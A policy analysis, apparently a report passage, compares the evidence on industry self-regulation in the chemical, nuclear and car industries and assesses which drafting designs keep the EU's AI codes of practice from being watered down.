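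A safety code could increase pollution, possibly by reassuring the people who would otherwise have put pressure on firms. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed its code. Members may have gained some protection from each other's accidents whether or not they polluted less.

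### Accidents

The same code seems to have worked better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, again used instrumental variables and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, a fall of about 15% measured against the accident rate implied by the first estimate.

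The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code fell by an estimated 5.75 per 100 plants, more than the estimated fall in all accidents together. That difference is hard to explain except as a product of the statistical model.

Firms have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy equipment, injure staff and stop production, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on neighbours. A code that mostly spreads good methods can therefore help prevent accidents but do little to reduce pollution. AI developers likewise have more reason to meet some safety duties than others. A developer has a strong commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its model, so it may welcome shared advice on security, but it has much less reason to pay for an outside evaluation that could delay a release.

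### Adding outside certification

Critics had long said that Responsible Care needed outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) recount in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* how the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, phoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those (about 19 plants) answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry. When the group repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

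From 2005, the association required every member to be certified by independent auditors every three years. This was close to an ideal test of outside checking because the same association still ran the code. Two studies compared changes at member plants after 2005 with changes at non-member plants over the same years. If accidents fell by a fifth in both groups, for example, the studies would attribute none of the drop to certification.

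*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. An early version of the emissions study had found a benefit, which Li and colleagues cited in 2014 as a sign that certification can help where a code is failing, but the published version did not find that benefit.

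Auditors certified a plant's management practices, which may have been the wrong thing to check. A plant with an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets could pass even if the targets it set were easy. The law also came to require most of what the code did. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, 87% of the Responsible Care code went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. By then non-members had to do most of the same things, so certification had little extra to enforce.

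The EU Code provides for outside evaluators to test the model itself, which is more like measuring a factory's emissions than checking how it is managed. The Code also includes a duty to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, which concerns management. The chemical evidence gives more reason to worry about management clauses, even when an outsider checks compliance.

| Study | Method | Plants and years | Result | Main threat to validity |
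|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Compares yearly improvement at members and non-members | 3,606 plants, 1987 to 1996 | Slower improvement at members, not significant after controlling for fixed differences | Unmeasured differences between members and non-members |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, working paper | Instrumental variables | 2,735 plants, 1988 to 2001 | Between a 2% cut and a 12% rise in air pollution per employee | Plants with the same owner may share technology |
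| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Instrumental variables, then matching | 2,963 plants, 1988 to 2001 | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year | The two methods give very different sizes |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Before and after certification, against non-members | 821 plants, 1996 to 2010 | No discernible effect on emissions | Other changes around 2005 may have affected the two groups differently |
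| Li and colleagues | Before and after certification, against non-members | 1,136 plants, 1996 to 2010 | No significant effect on accidents | Accidents are rare, so the study could miss a modest effect |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Supporters of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The American nuclear industry set it up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, on the advice of a panel President Jimmy Carter had appointed. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation.

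INPO writes its own standards and inspects plants against them. According to slides published by CSIS, companies help develop the standards, but INPO makes the decisions. For example, an industry advisory group worked with INPO's staff on *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Inspection teams include people from other nuclear companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's board consists entirely of executives from the companies INPO inspects.

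On paper, INPO is even closer to industry control than Responsible Care, but it puts much more pressure on its members. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly conference where chief executives see the companies ranked from best to worst in a closed session. INPO's rating of a plant also affects what the owner pays the industry's collective insurer, so a poor inspection can cost the owner money even if no accident follows. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems.

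Executives put up with this because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk. Even so, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

INPO has no legal power over its members, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a company, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. A company that ignored INPO therefore had to consider what the NRC might do.

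Sources differ on how strong the NRC was. GAO's *Nuclear regulation*, a review by Congress's audit agency, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* found that the NRC had let safety problems persist at some plants, partly because it trusted operators' promises to make changes. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC's power to close a plant may have helped INPO even when the NRC was reluctant to use it.

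Rees concludes that self-regulation in the nuclear industry was surprisingly successful, and the account of how INPO worked is persuasive. But a detailed history of one industry can't show how safe the plants would have been without INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is a general problem in concentrated industries, where almost every firm adopts a programme at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO, the tighter rules or the added experience could each explain better results in the 1980s and 1990s.

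Much of the praise also comes from inside the industry. In a presentation at Stanford's CISAC, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credited its success to five factors, including independence from its board, its members and the regulator. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with inspectors, but the public has to take the results largely on trust.

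INPO's methods may be hard to copy in AI. King and Lenox note that nuclear companies were fewer than chemical companies and that regulation limited how much they competed with each other. An electricity company in Ohio lost little by showing an engineer from Georgia how it maintained its pumps, but an AI developer could lose its lead by letting a rival's engineers inspect its newest model. AI companies could still pay for a joint inspectorate with its own staff, but they would have to trust it with secrets that nuclear companies mostly didn't have.

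### The European carmakers' agreement

Unlike Responsible Care, the carmakers' agreement had a single number that everyone could follow. In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised the European Commission that new cars sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission negotiated the target with the industry and said it would propose a law if the carmakers missed it.

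They missed the target. By 2008 the average had fallen to about 154 grams, a cut of roughly 32 of the promised 46 grams, or 70%. Because the target applied to the association as a whole, a company that kept selling heavy cars could leave the cuts to makers of small ones, which is the free-riding problem that Dawson and Segerson described.

In 2009 the EU adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, with a separate target for each manufacturer and fines for every gram above it. The Commission had wanted the limit to apply in full from 2012, but legislators delayed this until 2015, so the industry still had influence when legislators wrote the rules. By 2015 average emissions were about 120 grams. They had fallen by about 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008 and by nearly 5 grams a year from 2008 to 2015.

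This comparison has no control group either. Fuel prices, the financial crisis and national taxes on high-emission cars also affected what people bought. The figures come from laboratory tests, and the gap between those tests and real driving widened considerably over the same period, so part of the measured improvement did not occur in real driving. A measurable target makes failure easy to see, but it also gives companies a reason to improve their test results rather than their cars.

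The agreement also shows that the threat of a law does not guarantee compliance. Carmakers knew for ten years that a law would probably follow if they failed, and they still fell short. They may have expected to weaken the law when it came, as firms do in Glachant's model, and they did partly weaken it.

### When firms keep their promises

The chemical, nuclear and car cases each concern one industry's code. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked more generally what makes organisations follow through on a promise to regulate themselves. They studied a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

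Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

A threat can affect joining and compliance differently, so the result on threats may not contradict the idea of a shadow of hierarchy, though it seems to. Suppose a regulator tells two companies to sign a code or face an investigation, and both sign. One had meant to do the work anyway, while the other wanted only to avoid the investigation and stops complying once the regulator leaves. The threat has done little for safety, even though it persuaded another company to sign. The signing game leaves this out because every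 signatory in it complies. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that regulators would need to keep watching the reluctant signatories.

Selection is the main threat to this study too. Companies that volunteer without pressure may care more about compliance, and regulators don't choose at random which facilities to watch. If they focus on those with bad records, the benefit of surveillance could be larger than it looks. Air pollution inspectors also had decades of experience and clear legal limits to enforce, which the AI Office does not yet have.

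### Separating authorship from the other conditions

| Code | Who wrote the rule | Outside checks | Threat of a binding rule | Measurable outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association | None at first, then reviews by other companies | Fear of regulation after Bhopal; the law gradually covered most of the code | Emissions and accidents | No fall in pollution from membership; probably fewer accidents |
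| Responsible Care from 2005 | The trade association | Independent auditors, who certified management practices | Most of the code was already law | Emissions and accidents | No detectable effect of certification |
| INPO | INPO, with company experts | INPO inspected with staff from other companies; the NRC also inspected | Binding rules already existed, and the NRC could close plants | Plant performance, though severe accidents are too rare to compare | Probably safer plants, with the cause uncertain |
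| Carmakers' agreement | The carmakers, in negotiation with the Commission | Official tests and public monitoring | An explicit threat of a law | Grams per kilometre, in the laboratory | About 70% of the promised cut, then a law |

These cases can't separate the effect of authorship from the effects of the other three conditions, because industry helped write every one of the codes. Authorship changed clearly only when a law replaced the car agreement, and individual targets and fines began at the same time. The faster progress after 2008 could have come from any of these changes.

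INPO's apparent success is evidence that a code can work even when industry writes it. Responsible Care's record after 2005 is evidence that adding an outside auditor isn't enough to fix a failing code. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes have outside pressure, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum for making new rules. This list doesn't require outsiders to write the rules.

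But whoever writes a code also decides what auditors can check. The chemical association's code had no pollution limits, so even a strict auditor had no limit to enforce. If the code had required a 30% cut in pollution, auditors could have failed a plant for missing it. Having the association write the code may therefore have weakened the effect of certification, although the studies didn't test this.

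The industry bodies that write codes also differ from one another. The chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it continued to defend their interests while running the code. INPO has its own technical staff and deals only with nuclear safety. An AI code written by a lobbying association could differ from one written by a specialist inspectorate, even if the same companies paid for both.

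A fair test would need two codes on the same subject with different authors but the same checks and penalties. Australia's online safety rules come closest, because one regulator enforces both the codes that industry wrote and the standards that replaced the codes it rejected. But the codes and standards cover different services, so a difference in results could come from the services rather than the authors.

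## Which drafting processes resist weakening

Nobody has run an experiment in which similar AI codes go through different drafting processes. The closest comparison is between the EU's two AI codes, which the same office organised under the same law. The newer code went through a more open process, but its drafters still made outside testing optional.

### The code on AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them. Organisations that use AI systems (deployers) must label deepfakes and some published text. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the AI-content code) sets out how to do both. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the process began in September 2025, and six independent experts appointed by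 the AI Office led the drafting. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026.

AI providers, makers of detection tools, associations of deployers, civil society groups and academics took part, invited by the AI Office to the plenaries, working groups and technical workshops, according to the European Commission. The drafters also heard from member states and presented their progress to members of the European Parliament. The Commission counts "over 187" participants, but the drafters report 187 written submissions to the consultation, so the Commission may have confused the two.

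| | The Code | The AI-content code |
|---|---|---|
| Lead drafters | 13 independent experts | Six independent experts |
| Submissions to the opening consultation | 427 | 187 |
| Public drafts before the final text | Three | Two |
| Days for written comments on each draft | 14, 27 and 19 | 37 and 25 |
| Workshops | Several for providers only | Open to all participants and observers |
| Records | Provider workshop minutes reportedly withheld from other participants | Participant lists and working group minutes published |

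The open workshops didn't rule out private conversations. The drafters mention "additional feedback from other stakeholders" without naming them.

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) called for companies to test their marking tools with independent experts "where appropriate". *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provided only that companies "may" involve such experts. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) kept that wording and let companies use their own internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

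| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts in testing | Where appropriate | Optional | Optional |
| Marking built into the underlying model | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Detecting AI content that carries no mark | Required of model providers | Optional | Optional |
| Invisible watermark in text | Required | Very short text exempt | Very short text exempt, but required above 200 tokens (short chunks of text) |
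| Making different companies' detection tools work together | Shared tools, or another suitable method | A common interface and a second, public watermark | One of several methods, by 2 February 2027 |

Most of the loosening came in the second draft. Bertuzzi (2026), in *GenAI developers, users see toned down EU code of practice*, reported at the time that this draft softened several commitments and scaled back the marking requirements. In its comparison, *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026), the law firm Cooley points out that companies building on someone else's model could no longer assume it came with a watermark. But the final text added a firm date and a clear length threshold, which make breaches easier to show.

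The AI Office held another round of meetings after the second draft. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* reports that, in discussions of third-party assessment, industry worried about burdens while civil society and academics asked for stronger safeguards. The use of outside experts remained optional.

### What the signatures show

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported more than 180 signatories on 31 July, two days before the duties began to apply. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, including 56 that had signed both. The 163 (61%) that had signed only the deployers' section had made no promise about marking or detection. Local offices of two agency networks, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 of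 the signatures. Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors also signed.

The signatures show that open workshops and published participant lists need not drive large developers away. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. Amazon and xAI were not on the November list, although Amazon had signed the whole Code and xAI had signed its safety chapter.

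The number of signatures can't show that the AI-content code is strict, because a mild code attracts more signatures than a demanding one. Not signing is also unusually inconvenient, because a company then has to convince national authorities, one by one, that its own methods are adequate.

The signatures also don't show that anyone complies. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Before the rules took effect, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

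### Drafters with no financial tie to the companies

A drafter who owns no shares in an AI company and doesn't work for one loses nothing by writing a strict clause. The best evidence that this helps is that the Code's chairs kept external evaluation compulsory despite industry opposition. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its own pledge to pause training without asking anyone.

The AI-content code is evidence to the contrary, since its drafters were also independent. Independent drafters can resist companies, but nothing requires them to, and they may want signatures as much as the officials who appointed them do. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, said providers had "obtained important concessions" in the final Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

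Independence rules can also be too narrow. A rule on current shareholdings doesn't cover a job offer that arrives a month after the code is finished, or a contractor who summarises comments for the drafters and also sells services to AI companies. The AI Office could publish the drafters' declarations of interest, apply the same rule to contractors, and bar drafters from working for signatories for a year or two afterwards. A long ban would deter good candidates, particularly if the drafting is unpaid.

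Companies object, often correctly, that outsiders don't know how their systems work. But an engineer can explain a test to the drafters without writing the clause on who has to run it. The drafters could put technical questions to every provider in writing and ask independent laboratories to check the answers. They could also recruit people who have left the industry, as the AI Office did with one of the Code's vice-chairs.

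For a technical safety duty, independent drafting probably matters most at the beginning, because it makes the first draft more likely to include a requirement that is awkward for companies. Companies then have to argue for removing it.

### Equal or publicly logged access

If every group can attend the same meetings, a company can't make a claim about cost or feasibility without giving its critics a chance to answer. A public log of who asked for which change gives critics a similar chance afterwards. The EPA study is the best evidence that access needs attention, because industry's advantage was far greater in informal contacts than in formal comments. But it doesn't show that equal access would have produced stricter rules.

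The AI-content code came much closer to equal access, but several duties still became optional. They might have been weakened further if providers had met the drafters alone, but there is no version of the code drafted that way to compare, so the case shows only that open workshops are not enough to prevent weakening.

Drafting can also move to bodies where the access rules don't apply. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) explains that the EU's inclusiveness rules don't bind the agreements under which European bodies adopt ISO and IEC standards, because those agreements are private. By ISO's own figures, consumer interests make up less than 1% of the recorded participants in its technical bodies. An equal-access rule for a European committee achieves little if the committee starts from a text that companies have already settled elsewhere.

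Both EU codes took about nine months, so opening the workshops didn't obviously cause the delay that some people fear from inclusion, though the AI-content code covers a narrower subject. One drawback of giving people longer to comment on fewer drafts is that nobody outside the process could comment on the final changes to the AI-content code before publication.

Openness could also reveal security details. If a company tells the drafters how someone might steal its model, the minutes shouldn't repeat it. But a log can record that the company asked to make outside security reviews optional, and that it gave cost as the reason, without describing any weakness. The technical evidence can go into a confidential annex that the regulator and an independent expert can read.

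*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a response to the Code by the human rights organisation WITNESS, asks the Commission to end closed-door sessions with industry. A log of all contacts would be easier to enforce than a ban, because companies will always have legitimate reasons to speak to officials. The log would probably make it harder to quietly remove a safety duty, particularly where a company describes its costs differently to the drafters and to its investors.

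### Published reasons for every change

Drafters who have to explain a change in public may be more reluctant to make it, and other participants can challenge a bad reason before the next draft. The explanations for the Code's second and third drafts let outsiders trace several cuts to providers. This is good evidence that published reasons help outsiders understand a change, but much weaker evidence that they prevent one. American agencies also explain their final rules, but most of the significant changes in the EPA study still weakened the rule.

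General explanations of changes are of little use. In the second draft of the AI-content code, Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that they had made measures voluntary if these went beyond the AI Act, but they didn't list the measures or explain the legal reasoning for each. The final text also contained important changes, but it had no introductory statement from the chairs. For example, the second draft allowed a company to replace two layers of marking with a single technique only if independently verified benchmarks showed that this worked equally well. The final text accepts documented internal testing until recognised benchmarks exist, subject to review by the authorities.

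A better rule would require a table showing the old wording, the new wording, who asked for each change, and why the drafters agreed to it. The rule would also cover the final text. If the drafters changed 60 duties and needed an hour to explain each change, the work would take six people ten hours each. The table would have to leave out grammar corrections and other trivial edits, or it would become another long document that only well-funded groups have time to read.

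This design should help most against vague wording, because drafters would be uncomfortable publishing an explanation such as "We replaced three days with 'promptly' because companies asked for flexibility."

### A legal minimum

A law can set a level of protection that no code may go below. Drafters then can't weaken that protection to get companies to sign, and a company that refuses to sign still has to provide it.

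The AI Act explicitly requires incident reporting but not publication, and incident reporting held up better in the drafting of the Code, though incident deadlines were also less controversial. The Commission's fine against X is stronger evidence about enforcement, because X had already left the disinformation code.

But a legal minimum can become a maximum. Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and doesn't mention outside testers. The AI-content code's drafters treated anything beyond the Act as voluntary, and the Commission presents the code's lack of added obligations as an advantage. If a law requires only that a model be evaluated, companies therefore have an argument against a code that specifies who should evaluate it.

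A minimum also fails if nobody checks the code against it clause by clause, which is how the exemption for missing energy data stayed in the Code.

Legislators can move a contested protection into the law itself. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups objected that the Code's third draft had made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. The 2026 ban on AI systems meant for making such intimate images is narrower than a duty to assess what a general-purpose model might produce, but companies cannot avoid it by declining to sign the Code.

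For external evaluation, the equivalent would be a sentence in Article 55 requiring a qualified outsider to test the most capable models before release. The code would then specify how long the tests last and what they cover. Putting those details in the law would be a mistake, because tests become outdated faster than legislators can amend it.

### A credible fallback rule

A fallback rule protects a code by making refusal to cooperate less attractive to companies and by giving the regulator something to use if the drafters produce a poor text. In the signing game, it added more protection than an independent drafter did. The best real-world evidence comes from Australia, where the regulator refused codes drafted by industry, and its replacement for one of them covered duties that the industry had left out.

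The threat alone is less reliable, as the European carmakers' missed target showed. A refusal also takes time, during which the duty may not apply to anyone.

The EU's version is weak because it depends on the AI Office finding a code inadequate, and officials who have spent nine months organising a code will be reluctant to declare it a failure.

The Commission could make the threat more believable by publishing a draft of the fallback before negotiations start and setting a date for it to take effect unless an adequate code exists. Companies would then know what they would face without one. The draft should be demanding, since a mild one would encourage companies to hold out for it.

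A binding fallback applies to companies whether or not they sign, so their possible refusal is not the decisive objection to strict codes that people often take it to be. When a company refuses, the drafters lose its goodwill and perhaps some of its technical help, and the regulator may face a lawsuit. These losses matter, but removing a safety duty for everyone to please one company is worse.

A regulator's fallback rule is likely to keep a duty from being weakened if the regulator already knows how to write that duty. It is less useful for a new kind of model evaluation, because companies will notice if the regulator has no workable rule of its own.

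### External evaluation written into the code

Outside evaluation mainly protects a code after adoption. If a company's own staff decide whether a model is dangerous, they can weaken a strict threshold by interpreting it loosely. An outside reviewer makes that harder, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

Outside certification in Responsible Care showed that adding an auditor doesn't guarantee anything. Testing the model itself may work better than certifying management practices, but nobody has yet shown that compulsory outside testing reduces harm.

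The evaluator's independence matters as much as the duty to have models evaluated. A laboratory that gets half its income from one developer has a reason to understate problems with that developer's model. The AI Office could choose the laboratory and pay it from a fee on all providers of models with systemic risk. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposes requiring independent audits for high-risk models and allowing supervised self-assessment for lower-risk ones. This would reserve scarce evaluators for high-risk models, but developers would argue about which models count as high-risk.

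Outside testers may learn things that would help an attacker. The Code therefore lets companies reject assessors who won't protect confidential information, and regulators also have confidentiality duties. A company can also give testers access on its own premises. These measures don't remove the risk of a leak, but the company's employees could leak the same information.

Companies have strong reasons to oppose external evaluation, and in both EU codes it was one of the duties they could try to make optional during drafting. It therefore needs to be protected by a legal minimum or a fallback.

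### Paid public-interest experts

Independent experts, if paid, could stay in a technical negotiation after small organisations have run out of time, and could read the clauses that journalists ignore. An expert who charges €80 an hour and spends ten hours a month on each of five standards would cost €4,000 a month, which is very little for a large AI company but a lot for a small charity.

Researchers have documented the shortage well, mainly through interviews, but they don't seem to have compared committees with and without paid public-interest experts. In CEN-CENELEC's *Inclusiveness as a common objective in AI standardization*, JTC 21's inclusiveness group describes measures that are cheaper than paying experts, including a newsletter with more than 100 subscribers, planned webinars, and indicators of how inclusive each working group is. These help people find out what is happening,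 but someone still has to pay for the time they spend in meetings.

Money is also of little use to participants who lack rights in the drafting process. According to ECOS, European civil society groups that want to join ISO or IEC work directly must apply to each committee separately and win its approval, and even then they can comment but not vote. An expert might also attend every committee meeting but have no say in a small drafting group that rewrites the text elsewhere.

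Whoever pays the experts could influence them. A public fund with fixed terms would be safer than grants from AI companies or from a ministry that wants a quick agreement. The experts should also declare their other clients, since a consultant who represents consumers could also be working for a developer.

Paid experts will probably have the most effect on details such as error rates, sample sizes and exemptions. They are less likely to change a decision that the companies' chief executives and the Commission have already agreed on.

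### Reviews that make loosening harder than tightening

AI codes need regular revision, and each revision is another chance to weaken them. An asymmetric rule would let drafters tighten a duty through the ordinary process but set extra conditions for loosening one, such as published evidence, a longer comment period and a favourable opinion from the AI Board.

No AI code seems to make its own duties harder to remove than to add. The AI Office will review the AI-content code at least every two years, but it has announced no higher bar for removing a duty. California lets a developer loosen its framework as easily as tighten it.

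The AI-content code does apply the idea to companies' tools. A company may replace a detection tool only if the new one works at least as well and still recognises older content. If the company stops providing a detection tool altogether, it must hand the tool to the authorities. Under a similar rule for safety duties, a developer could replace a 20-day evaluation with an automated five-day one after showing that the new test finds at least as many dangerous abilities. This would also address the main objection to asymmetric rules, that they preserve obsolete tests.

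A more difficult problem is that companies will fight harder to keep a duty out of the code if they know it will be hard to remove. A trial period could help, with the stricter rule for loosening duties applying only after the first review.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposes separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk, so that drafters can finish or revise one without reopening the others. WITNESS supports updating the Code's three chapters separately. Separate codes would make it harder to trade a safety clause for a copyright clause. But authors and publishers would have little reason to attend the safety meetings, so the companies might face less opposition there.

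### One duty in two processes

A hypothetical clause might read, "Before release, an outside laboratory spends 20 working days testing the model's ability to help make biological weapons, and sends the full results to the AI Office." In the weak process, a trade association writes the code and meets officials privately, while the strong process combines all eight designs.

| Step | How the weak process could lose the duty | How the strong process could still lose it |
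|---|---|---|
| First draft | The association writes "suitably independent testing", which a separate team inside the company can provide | The drafters have never run such a test and choose the wrong abilities to test for |
| Meetings | Companies say there are too few laboratories, and nobody present can disagree | A company persuades the drafters in a conversation that nobody logs |
| Redrafting | "Will" becomes "may" without explanation | The drafters publish a weak legal argument for the change, and the critics run out of time to answer it |
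| Approval | Officials check only that the code mentions testing | The regulator finds the clause inadequate but has no fallback ready |
| Signing | The developer of the most dangerous model stays out and tests its own model | The developer challenges the fallback in court and releases the model while the case continues |
| Use | The company hires a laboratory that depends on it for income | The laboratory does an honest test and misses the danger |
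| Review | The association cuts 20 days to five | Companies present a flattering comparison between the old test and a quicker one |

The argument about laboratories shows what the extra procedure can achieve. Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need testing, and each test takes a specialist team 20 days. The 20 tests would take 400 days, so two teams working 200 days a year would be enough. If the companies have told the drafters that the industry would need ten teams, a laboratory at the same meeting could challenge that figure.

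The companies might then reply that they tend to release models in the same month, so five teams would be needed. The drafters should want to hear this inside knowledge, because they could then stagger the tests or allow an extension when every team is busy. In the weak process, the same problem could become a reason to drop the duty.

In the weak process, the duty probably disappears in the first draft, before anyone outside the industry sees it. The strong process is most vulnerable at redrafting if the law doesn't specify who must test the model. A legal minimum that specifies an outside tester would close that gap, and the fallback would cover a company that refuses to sign the code.

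### How strong the evidence is

The ranking below reflects the evidence that each design keeps a duty strong, not the quality of the studies. "Tested" means that someone has used the design, or something close to it, with a visible result, usually in only one or two cases.

| Rank | Design | Status | Best evidence | Likely effect on a technical safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credible fallback rule | Tested | Moderate: Australia replaced a refused code with a stricter standard, but a threat alone failed with carmakers | Keeps the duty in place, if the regulator can write a workable rule |
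| 2 | Legal minimum | Tested | Moderate to weak: explicit duties fared better in the Code, but the AI-content code's drafters treated the law as a maximum | Protects whatever the law names, and little else |
| 3 | Drafters with no financial tie | Tested | Mixed: outside testing stayed compulsory in one EU code and became optional in the other | Gets demanding clauses into the first draft |
| 4 | External evaluation in the code | Tested in other forms | Mixed: no detectable effect from certifying management, and little evidence yet on testing models | Makes it harder to evade other duties after adoption |
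| 5 | Equal or logged access | Tested once | Weak: the AI-content code had open workshops and still lost several duties | Exposes doubtful claims about cost and feasibility |
| 6 | Published reasons | Tested | Weak: reasons help outsiders trace changes, but rarely seem to stop them | Discourages unexplained vague wording |
| 7 | Paid public-interest experts | Only argued for | Interviews and participation figures show the need, not the effect | Could improve scrutiny of technical details |
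| 8 | Reviews that make loosening harder | Only argued for | Past revisions show the problem, and the AI-content code has a similar rule for detection tools | Could stop gradual erosion, but may make the first negotiation harder |
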